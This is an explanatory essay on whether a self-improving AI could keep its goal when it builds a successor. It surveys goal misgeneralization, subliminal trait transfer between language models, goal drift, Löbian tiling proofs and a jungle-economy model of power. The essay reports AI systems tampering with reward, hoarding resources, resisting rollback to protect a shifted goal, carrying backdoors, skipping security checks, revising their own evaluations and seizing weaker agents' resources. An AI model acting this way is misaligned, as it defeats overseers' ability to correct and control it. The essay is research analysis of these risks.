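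People can care about things they never perceive. Another commenter in the same discussion could care about the number of ducks in a pond near a childhood home, and wouldn't take a drug just to believe there were more. This doesn't show that training gives AIs such goals, but a goal about the world may be simpler to learn than one about the agent itself. An AI that works alone can plan by tracking what is in the box, and it gains nothing by also tracking who put it there. So Salib's argument supports a self-referential default mainly for AIs that train among other agents and get reward only for their own work.

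An AI's goal may be hard to infer from its behaviour. A commenter on Dai's post notes that an agent that expects to meet deceptive adversaries will behave selfishly. An AI that only wanted a full box would therefore hoard metal if it thought other agents would steal it. A better test would be to introduce a more productive agent that the AI had every reason to trust, and see whether the AI gave up the metal.

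## Whether a successor acquires its creator's goal

An AI that wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, would gain from a more capable successor with the same goal. But producing one by machine learning would be difficult, because the successor would learn its goal in training, and the AI could only influence that goal by choosing how to train it. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.

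### What the original can copy

The original could train the successor with the same objective function it was trained on. But goal misgeneralization may have left the original pursuing something that merely correlated with a high score on that function.

Salib compares goal misgeneralization with human evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, yet nobody before Darwin had fitness as a goal. People wanted things like food and sex, which usually led to more descendants. Learning about evolution hasn't changed what people want. Few people would give up the goal of not starving for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile.

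Langosco and colleagues trained an AI in a virtual environment where each key opened one chest, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Chests always outnumbered keys, so the AI did best by collecting every key. The researchers then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

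Salib gives three reasons to expect the same from capable agents in general:

- Many goals correlate with the intended one during training. An AI probably earns its first rewards by pursuing one of these, and later training builds on it.
- Concrete goals are easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about the number of their descendants.
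- An AI that cared about the score itself might tamper with it, and developers discard AIs that they catch doing so.

### Bending and casting metal

Suppose the original earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips, and learned to value the bending rather than the paperclips. It now uses the same objective function to train a more capable successor. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards for doing so, and learns to value casting. The successor scores higher on the objective function than the original did, but it wastes metal as far as the original's goal is concerned, because it casts metal that could have been bent.

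Each AI would then have a reason to destroy the other, as in Salib's steel story, so Salib concludes that the original would do better not to build the successor.

Having both AIs optimize a shared objective function wouldn't help pass on the original's goal, because the original values bending and the shared score rises when the successor casts. The function determines what training rewards, but each AI still learns its own goal from those rewards. If the original retrained itself on this function, it too might become an AI that values casting.

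The example shows how the two goals could differ, but not that they usually would. If Langosco and colleagues had trained a second AI in the same environment, it would have had the same reason to collect every key, and the two AIs might well have shared the same mistaken goal. Salib's three reasons explain why a learned goal may differ from the objective function. To argue that a successor's goal may also differ from the original's, he adds that a more capable successor has to invent better methods and may come to value them for their own sake. This is a serious problem for an original that values a method, such as bending. An original that valued finished paperclips would be satisfied with a successor that valued casting, as long as the successor kept casting paperclips.

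### Passing on a learned goal

To build a successor that shares its goal, an AI would have to pass on the goal it actually learned. At least in current machine learning, a learned goal is spread across billions of parameters, so an AI can't simply copy it the way it could copy an objective function. Salib therefore thinks the AI would first have to fully interpret its own network, which is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI.

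The original might be able to pass on its goal without reading its own network. It could watch the successor work and reward whatever it liked, much as people train language models by rating their answers. It could also start with a copy of its own weights, which already contain the goal, and train the copy further. Neither method is certain to work, because the successor might learn to value the original's approval instead of bending, and further training might alter the copied goal. Both depend on whether training carries the goal over, which researchers can test.

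One critic of Salib argued that the simpler an AI's utility function is, the more easily the AI could guarantee that an improved version shared it. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips could improve itself with some confidence, while an AI with complicated humane values would have to hold back, so the AIs most dangerous to people would be the least cautious. Another reader doubted that simplicity matters so much, arguing that aligning a system to 100 requirements is probably not much easier than aligning it to 1,000, because the main obstacle is delegating reliably to a more capable agent at all.

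Simplicity would help most if the goal were also explicit, meaning that the AI used a written formula for it when planning. The AI could then copy the formula into its successor and check the copy. But a goal that is simple to state can still exist only as a pattern in a network's weights, with no formula to copy.

### Improvements that may leave the goal alone

Other critics reply that an AI could become far more capable without training a successor. It could run on faster processors, make more copies of itself, build a better model of the world, or train narrow AIs for particular jobs. None of these obviously gives the agent in charge a new goal.

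Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but points out that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would be more likely to notice. He also doubts that extra speed is entirely harmless. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would approach problems differently from the person it copied, and would struggle with a world that seemed to move slowly. A much faster AI might develop new priorities for similar reasons.

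Salib told his critics that his argument is about improvements that could plausibly change an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He also thought that safer improvements were less likely to transform an AI's capabilities. Narrowing the argument this way makes it easier to defend, but casts doubt on his prediction that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level if AIs get to decide. He expects AIs at that level to recognize the danger and wait until they have solved alignment. If safer improvements, such as better hardware and knowledge, can take an AI well beyond that level, his prediction could be wrong even if he is right about learned goals.

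Learning from experience may also make an agent less safe, even if its weights don't change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent with fixed weights that summarized strategies from its past work and consulted them later. After three rounds of software tasks, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% before it had any memories, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This doesn't establish that the agent's final goal changed, since a long list of strategies for getting work done might have made refusal less likely. But an agent building a successor couldn't assume that keeping the successor's weights fixed would preserve a particular behaviour.

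Another suggestion is to make changes in small steps, test the AI after each one, and restore a backup if its goal has shifted. Salib answered that an AI whose goal had shifted would want to protect the new goal, so it wouldn't want to go back. Stopping just before the shift would require interpreting the relevant parameters and monitoring them closely. Keeping the original running alongside the modified version removes part of this difficulty, because the unchanged original can judge each step. The original still needs tests that can detect a shift, and shifts too small to detect might add up.

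### When small errors grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out which small errors accumulate. They took the model in which Everitt and colleagues had proved that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes to itself, and made the agent slightly imperfect.

Their main case is the ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility. Let π₁ be its first policy and πₜ the policy that it has adopted by step *t*. Let Q(*h*, π) be the discounted utility that the agent can expect from step *t* onwards, after history *h*, if π chooses its next action. The agent has to be an ε-optimizer at the start, and neither its utility function nor its beliefs may depend on the self-modifications themselves. Then, for every *t*,

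E[Q(*h*, πₜ)] ≥ E[Q(*h*, π₁)] − min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

As before, γ is the weight of each step relative to the previous one, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility the agent could obtain. The possible loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step until it reaches that maximum.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the maximum is 10, and ε is 0.01. The agent could be losing everything by step 67, but a loss of 10 at that step, discounted to the first step, is only 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's margin of 0.01. The agent can therefore count as nearly optimal when it adopts a policy that will ruin its later performance.

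Errors of knowledge behave differently. An agent might have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too steeply. If it optimizes perfectly, it never makes a change that looks worse by its own slightly wrong standard, so the possible loss stays constant. For an error of ε in the utility function, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). For an error of ε in beliefs, it is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same γ, the bounds are:

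| Imperfection | Largest loss at step 1 | At step 23 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short by up to 0.01 in total discounted utility | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs give probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong beliefs do far more damage at first, but only the imperfect optimizer can get worse with time.

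Tětek and colleagues show that an agent could come close to these worst cases, not that a typical agent would. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it. The agent never gives up more than ε by its own discounted standard. The deterioration matters to anyone who cares about the later steps for their own sake, such as designers who added discounting only to make planning manageable.

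The model has one agent and no successors, but a series of AIs that each built the next might deteriorate in the same way if each builder planned slightly carelessly and gave little weight to the distant future. If the original AI stayed in operation, it would at least keep its first policy and could compare that policy with its successors' behavior.

### Traits that pass between models

Experiments on language models suggest that a learned trait can pass to another model without anyone locating it in the network. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and train a "student" model on the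 rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, although it has never seen the instruction.

The effect seems to depend on how similar the two models are. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud's experiments the student had to have the same base model as the teacher, or one that behaved similarly. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training loss.

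The content of the data matters little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. More complex traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor, a tendency to hack when acting as an agent, and the ability to predict the outputs of a randomly initialized network, though the transfer was sensitive to the exact setup.

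The main reason for caution is that whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference is sensitive to the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was weak if the addition was too small or too large. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. Without training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The highest rate after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves was 50.4%, with Qwen's default system prompt. The same student's rate fell to 12.9% when they removed that prompt for the test.

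A student might also acquire something close to the teacher's trait but not the trait itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of these studies use teachers that like something, so the studies can't distinguish a student that shares the preference from one that merely has the concept in mind. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show a related trait, which a test for the teacher's trait can miss. A bending AI would have this problem if its successor took up casting.

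So Salib may be wrong that an AI has to read a learned goal to pass it on, but the route that avoids reading is unreliable. It works best between models that share a base, and a more capable successor might well have a different one. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed, though Vo and colleagues mention a result by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait between different architectures. An AI that could put its goal into words would probably do better to train its successor on them openly. The hidden route would matter for any part of the goal it couldn't put into words.

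### Drift over several generations

A goal that survives one round of training might still fade over several. Vo and colleagues tested this with a preference for owls. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 90 examples that named the owl, after which it mentioned owls in every test answer. They then had the model produce 30,000 continuations of number sequences, kept those without words, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Each copy produced the numbers used to train the next, for ten generations.

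Across three such lineages, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had chosen two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the share of owl answers might fall further in a typical lineage.

The researchers also found that a model can have a trait without showing it. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. After the researchers added one tenth-generation model's difference to the base model's activity, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the default prompt. An agent that tested its successor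 only by asking it questions could therefore be wrong about what the successor had inherited.

Traits that appear openly in the training data tend to last longer. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When each new model started from the initial model, traits mostly held steady or faded, though with enough data one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds. Traits rarely grew stronger. Of 270 trials that used documents as training data, 12 showed a rise of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later.

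The result changed when the researchers kept training the same model. In each round, they trained it to prefer its own latest answers to the initial model's, and some traits grew to an extreme. This was closer to self-modification than to building a successor. An agent that wanted to preserve its goal wouldn't necessarily want this, because the models often became repetitive or incoherent as the trait strengthened. Training on ordinary answers occasionally had a similar result. One "lucky" model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

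Other experiments measure whether safety training survives. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students that learned from a misaligned teacher became misaligned even though a filter had removed the teacher's misaligned outputs. They showed misalignment less often than the teacher did. Shao and colleagues tracked models that set themselves coding problems and learned by solving them. Over 200 steps of this training, the models' scores on a safety benchmark trended clearly downwards. This decline happened without a teacher passing on a bad trait, in training that rewarded solving problems and did nothing to maintain safety.

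None of these models was trying to preserve its goal, so the results show what training does when nobody guards against drift. An original model that took precautions might do better if it could measure the drift. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index", which measures changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs over rounds of self-improvement. Such an index can detect changes in behaviour, but a successor could pursue a different goal while producing similar outputs.

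Drift is harder to catch if the system can also revise its own tests. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which an AI's skills and the program that evaluated them developed together. Once the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, almost everything passed one of the measures. In another experiment, a flawed benchmark led a system to add an instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a language-model system's goals and constraints would survive if it revised the procedure that produces its successors many times.

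## Whether an agent can prove a more capable successor trustworthy

Because tests can miss a change of goal, an original agent whose goal is to make paperclips might want stronger evidence before it runs a successor. If it can read the successor's code, it could try to prove mathematically that the successor will never work against that goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have worked on this problem since at least 2012. They found that an agent runs into a logical problem when it tries to prove that a successor that reasons the same way will reason correctly.

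### Trusting an agent without predicting it

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. For the same reason, an agent can't know in detail what a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor's intelligence.

People do trust systems they can't predict. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and would be effective at it.

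Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent whose exact outputs one can't predict, especially an agent similar to oneself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving agent could reliably reason this way about its future versions. People reason this way about their future selves whenever they make plans. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of someone visiting a new city, who might plan a driving route beforehand but not each footstep, trusting their future self to work out the rest.

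In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled the problem using agents that approve building very similar agents, which have similar goals and approve similar agents in turn. They called these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the paperclip AI reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for basic arithmetic and for describing computer programs. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning it won't harm the AI's goal. It has designed a successor that follows the same rule but has far more computing power, so the successor will find proofs that the original never would.

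The original now tries to prove that running the successor is safe:

1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor takes an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
2. It assumes that if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. It concludes that if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is safe.

The original needs the assumption in the middle for every action the successor might take. Anyone who relies on T already acts as if the assumption were true, but the original can use it only if T proves it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when T can prove it.

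Write □X for "T proves X". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □X → X, then T proves X. In other words, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when it can also prove X itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

- Suppose that T proves □X → X but doesn't prove X.
- Add "X is false" to T as an axiom, and call the new theory T′. T′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "X is false" would amount to proving X in T.
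- T′ proves that T doesn't prove X, because X would be true if T did.
- T′ can also prove that if T doesn't prove X, then T′ is consistent, by repeating the reasoning above. It therefore proves its own consistency.
- Gödel's theorem rules this out for a consistent theory, so T must prove X after all.

So the original can use its assumption about an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor this way, the original would have to prove that every action the successor might take is safe, and it built the successor partly to avoid that work.

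The problem is worse for actions that are clearly unsafe. Let *b* be melting down the wire machines, and suppose T proves that *b* is unsafe. If T also proved "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that *b* is safe, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the original can't prove that statement in T, even though it knows *b* would be disastrous. To be certain that the successor would never find a proof in T that *b* is safe, the original would have to know that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't prove.

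This is the Löbian obstacle. The original can't escape it by adding "whatever T proves is true" to T as an axiom, because T would then prove □X → X for every X, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the original would find a proof that every successor was safe. Limiting the original's computing power doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

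The obstacle only prevents the original agent from proving T reliable using T alone, and does not make the successor dangerous. T may be entirely reliable, and an outside mathematician might have good reason to think so.

### Successors with weaker theories

The original agent could approve a successor that used a weaker theory. Adding every statement of the form "if T₀ proves X, then X" to a theory T₀ gives a theory T₁. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, since the added statements are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. Adding the same statements about T₁ gives T₂, and so on.

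An original that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can't approve any agent by this method, not even an exact copy of itself. Starting with T₁₀₀ only makes the chain longer. An original that combined all these theories could approve a successor that used any one of them, but it would have to choose a particular one, and the chain would then descend from that theory to T₀.

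Each generation could be faster and better informed than the last, but it would have less power to approve the next. That may be tolerable if the original needs only a few successors. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that researchers understand proof-based tiling fairly well when the chain of agents deferring to one another is finite. But an AI that wanted to keep improving indefinitely would eventually have to change its method.

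Fallenstein devised a construction called parametric polymorphism, in which the original and its successor can use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for a whole number that it never specifies. The agent tries to prove only that its goal will be safe for κ steps, not forever. If κ is greater than zero, the theory allows the agent to infer "the goal is safe for κ − 1 steps" from "this theory proves that the goal is safe for κ steps". That is enough for the original, because the successor starts one step later. The original proves directly that the present step is safe and relies on the successor for the remaining κ − 1, which makes κ steps in total.

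The rule is reliable for every value of κ. When κ is 0, it allows no inferences. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, the rule is also correct when κ is 6, because it only allows conclusions about five steps. The same reasoning applies each time κ increases by 1. An outsider can therefore conclude that the goal is safe forever, but the agent can't.

This approach only works for goals that an agent can check one step at a time, such as "The factory never stops." An agent could fail at a goal like "The factory opens someday" without any single step going wrong, so the approach doesn't cover it.

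With goals of that kind, an agent can also trust its successors too easily. Suppose the paperclip AI wants to switch on a new wire machine at some point, and accepts without proof that its successor's reasoning will be right. It reasons that its successor will act only in ways that guarantee the machine gets switched on, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and the machine is never switched on. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a good theory has to avoid both the endless delay of agents that trust their future selves without any reason and the inconsistency of agents that trust their own reasoning just because it is theirs.

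### Proving that a proof will exist

A forum post from 2025, *Working through a small tiling result*, offers a simpler fix. A program may have to answer either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designer wants it to accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, but every later program in the chain must accept the chocolate too.

In the obvious design, a program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors it might start. The program accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good. This design can't approve itself. To prove itself good, it would have to prove that any successor is good if T proves it good. It would have to prove this even for a successor that refuses chocolate, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

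The post changes the definition so that a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in this same sense. To show that it is good, the program has to show that if T proves a successor good, then T proves that successor good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts a program with the original design.

With the repair, the original proves, before it builds anything, that whenever there is a new successor, there will be a proof that this successor is good. It no longer has to prove in advance that all later successors will accept the chocolate. Anyone who wants to conclude that the chocolate is safe still has to trust T's proofs, and the program can't justify that trust.

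The post acknowledges that the idea is at least 13 years old and that the result is brittle. The new program would reject a successor that accepted other programs after proving that their goodness is provable. If T is reliable, such a successor is harmless, but T can't prove that. An original that insisted on this test might therefore reject good successors merely because they check programs slightly less directly than it does.

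### Reasoning with probabilities

A real agent would usually settle for high confidence. One commenter on the chocolate post asked whether it would be enough to prove that each generation would very likely keep accepting chocolate, with the permitted risk shrinking fast enough to keep the total small. If the first successor had a 1% chance of going wrong and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the chain became. The reply was that a realistic agent may well want such a guarantee, but would still need a reason to trust the probabilities.

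*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that probabilistic agents would tile.

Agents that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities also face a paradox. An example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one-half". If the agent knew that it gave the sentence a probability below one-half, it would be certain that the sentence was true. If it knew that it gave a probability of one-half or more, it would be certain that the sentence was false. Either certainty would contradict the probability it had given.

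Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a solution in 2013. Their agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. For example, it can give the paradoxical sentence a probability of one-half and know that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not know whether it is below one-half. The loss of precision is small, but Demski and colleagues note that the system isn't computationally feasible.

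Probabilistic agents may also want successors unlike themselves for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the coin in the usual way refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore prefer to be replaced by one with a different decision procedure.

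Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. An updateless agent pays the $10, so it has no reason to want a successor that decides differently.

Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that updateless agents tile under certain assumptions. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at the start. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, then for any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good policy produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent makes all its choices in advance, it never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

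The more relevant result is about an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing only that it will use the same decision rule later, not what it will choose. Its expectations about its own choices can leave it worse off. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, earning $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it will press red on the other, and it would benefit from a modification that made it press green both times.

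The theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It also assumes that a modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't cause further modifications. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent values its best later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows how good their next move will be before knowing what the move is. They concede that this assumption almost violates the requirement that an agent be unable to predict its successor.

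The later choices also come from the same decision rule and initial beliefs as the earlier ones, so the theorem describes a case closer to an agent trusting its future self than to an agent trusting a successor with a better way of thinking.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An original agent that reasoned this way would not need Vingean reflection, because if it knew that its successor would act rationally, it could work out exactly what the successor would do.

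A realistic original agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world, because it lacks the time to finish every calculation. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others published in 2016, assigns probabilities under this kind of uncertainty. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether mathematical statements are true, and the market price of each statement serves as its probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make money indefinitely without risking large losses. The probabilities may still be wrong, but not in an easily found pattern that a trader could exploit forever.

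A reasoner of this kind also comes to trust its later self. *Working through a small tiling result* explains that the reasoner learns over time to expect its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. If it is told that its future self will give some statement a probability of 80%, its own probability approaches 80%, even though it doesn't know how its future self will reach that figure. An original agent needs roughly this attitude towards a better-informed successor.

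However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, and early on such a reasoner can believe almost anything. This is a particular problem for an updateless agent, because it acts on the commitments it would have made at the start. Demski and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine the two approaches produced a rather poor version of updateless decision theory and no tiling theorem. They now conjecture that adding further conditions to logical induction would be enough.

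Other tiling results based on logical induction are also partial. *Seeking Collaborators*, a research agenda on tiling, mentions one "limited tiling result". *Probabilistic Tiling* lists conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would tile, and warns that the proof may have serious problems. Logical induction meets some of these conditions in the limit. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the requirement that an agent know the value of its best later choice. The agent may overestimate or underestimate this value, as long as the shortfall averages out to zero as it learns. To achieve the best possible outcome overall, it must also explore its environment.

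Long-run guarantees suit an agent that makes many small decisions and can recover from the bad ones. Building a more capable successor may be a single decision, and a mistake could destroy the original agent before its errors average out. Exploration has the same drawback if the agent must run successors to find out which are dangerous.

Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are far from offering significant practical advice. Present AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so the Löbian obstacle wouldn't physically stop one from building a successor without proving it trustworthy, just as people build AI systems without such a proof.

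### Why a future self is also a successor

Demski and Garrabrant treat all of this as part of robust delegation, the problem of getting a more intelligent successor to reliably pursue the goals of the agent that built it. The original agent decides what the successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense.

Delegation is difficult even when the successor wants to help. Demski and Garrabrant compare such a successor to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may want something that makes no sense given how the world works, and the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing which questions to ask. A successor might similarly find that the original agent's idea of a paperclip was too vague to settle whether some new kind of fastener counted.

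They also argue that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. An agent that is part of the world has no special access to its future self, which is one more thing in the environment that it can influence now but can't control later. An agent that learns for many years may become far more intelligent, and its earlier self needs some reason to trust what it will become.

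The derivation of the Löbian obstacle supports this claim because it applies even when the successor isn't a separate system. If the paperclip AI builds nothing and continues to use T tomorrow, it still can't prove in T that tomorrow's proofs will be right. By the same standard, an AI that refused to build a successor until it had such a proof would also have to refuse to rely on its own future proofs.

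In practice, trusting a successor differs from trusting a future self. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent that builds another agent has to deal more directly with value loading, the task of giving the new agent the right goal. A successor doesn't start out with the goal as a future self does. If the original's goal is a learned pattern with no written formula, the original may not be able to state what "safe" should mean in its proofs. A proof about a slightly wrong formula could be worse than useless, because a powerful successor would exploit the difference between the formula and the intended goal.

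This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. If the original agent tested 1,000 candidate successors and chose the one with the highest score, that score would probably be partly due to luck, and the successor would do less well afterwards. With enough candidates, some might also score well because they were good at manipulating the test.

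Quantilization is a precaution that limits how much harm an error in an agent's measure of success can do. The agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted set of actions instead of always taking the best one. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization would tile, or carry over from each agent to its successor, because an agent that chooses this way has no particular reason to build a successor that does the same.

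### Checking one action at a time

An original that stays in operation can approve its successor's actions one at a time instead of approving all of them in advance. It could require the successor to prove in T that each action is safe, and allow the action only after checking the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the original could benefit from proofs it would never have discovered. The tiling results above don't model this arrangement, so what follows is an inference from how they work.

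Once the original has checked a proof that a particular action is safe, it knows that the action is safe according to T. It doesn't need the general principle that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem allows T to prove "if T proves X, then X" when T proves X, and the successor has supplied a proof of X, the statement that the action is safe.

Programmers could use a similar arrangement for software that changes itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every such change has to carry a proof, programmers can prove things about the whole system even though its code changes while it runs. Amin suggests that this could provide new ways to organize self-improving systems.

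The main drawback is that the successor can do only what the original can check. If the successor devises 1,000 plans an hour and the original can check 50, then 95% of the plans have to wait. The original also never approves an action that is safe for reasons T can't express, or one whose proof depends on a discovery in chemistry that the original doesn't accept. The original could save time by approving broad plans and leaving the details to the successor, but it would then be trusting the successor's judgement about them.

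The obstacle also arises when the original decides whether to set up the arrangement at all. It can prove that no action will go ahead until it has checked a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that every such action will be safe, it needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe, which T can't prove. The reasoning in doubt is now the original's own future checking, but it would have to rely on its future reasoning even if it built nothing, so the successor adds no new difficulty in this respect. The definition from the chocolate problem fits well here because it requires only that each step have a proof when it is taken.

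All this assumes that the successor can't act without permission, which would be hard to guarantee with a more capable agent. The proofs also depend on the original's description of the factory, so even a valid proof that a machine is safe to run is of little use if someone has rewired the machine.

Checking proofs in a fixed theory doesn't require an agent, either. The original could leave approvals to a small proof-checking program and shut down. The original would have to stay for decisions the program can't make, such as whether to accept a new axiom from the successor or whether the description of the factory is still accurate. It would have to make those decisions without a proof.

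## Competition for resources between original and successor

An AI that can't prove its successor is trustworthy, or stop it from acting without permission, has to consider what resources the successor might take. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans modelled this competition and concluded that a paperclip-making AI would refuse to switch on an AI designed to gain power, because it would find the new AI as hard to control as people find the paperclip-making AI.

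Gans had sketched the idea in a 2017 post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* Stories in which a paperclip AI takes over the world assume that people can't control a more intelligent AI. They also assume, usually implicitly, that the paperclip AI can control whatever it builds or turns into. Gans asked why control should be hard for people but easy for the AI. A version of the paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026, but the model and proofs described here come from the 2018 text.

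### The jungle economy

Most economic models assume that people get what they want by trading. A sufficiently powerful AI could take what it wants instead, so Gans started from a model that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2007. In their "jungle" economy, every agent has a strength, and a stronger agent can take the resources of a weaker one. An agent loses no resources when it uses its strength, and agents can't form coalitions to make themselves stronger.

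Gans models people whose resources depend on their strength, then adds one AI. If the AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it takes everything. An AI that could make paperclips only from metal would leave timber alone. But it might spend some of its resources learning to make paperclips from timber, and then it would have a use for the timber too.

A new AI has no strength, so Gans lets it buy some. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and allows the AI to take everything that weaker people hold. It chooses *y* to make its net gain as large as possible:

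∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

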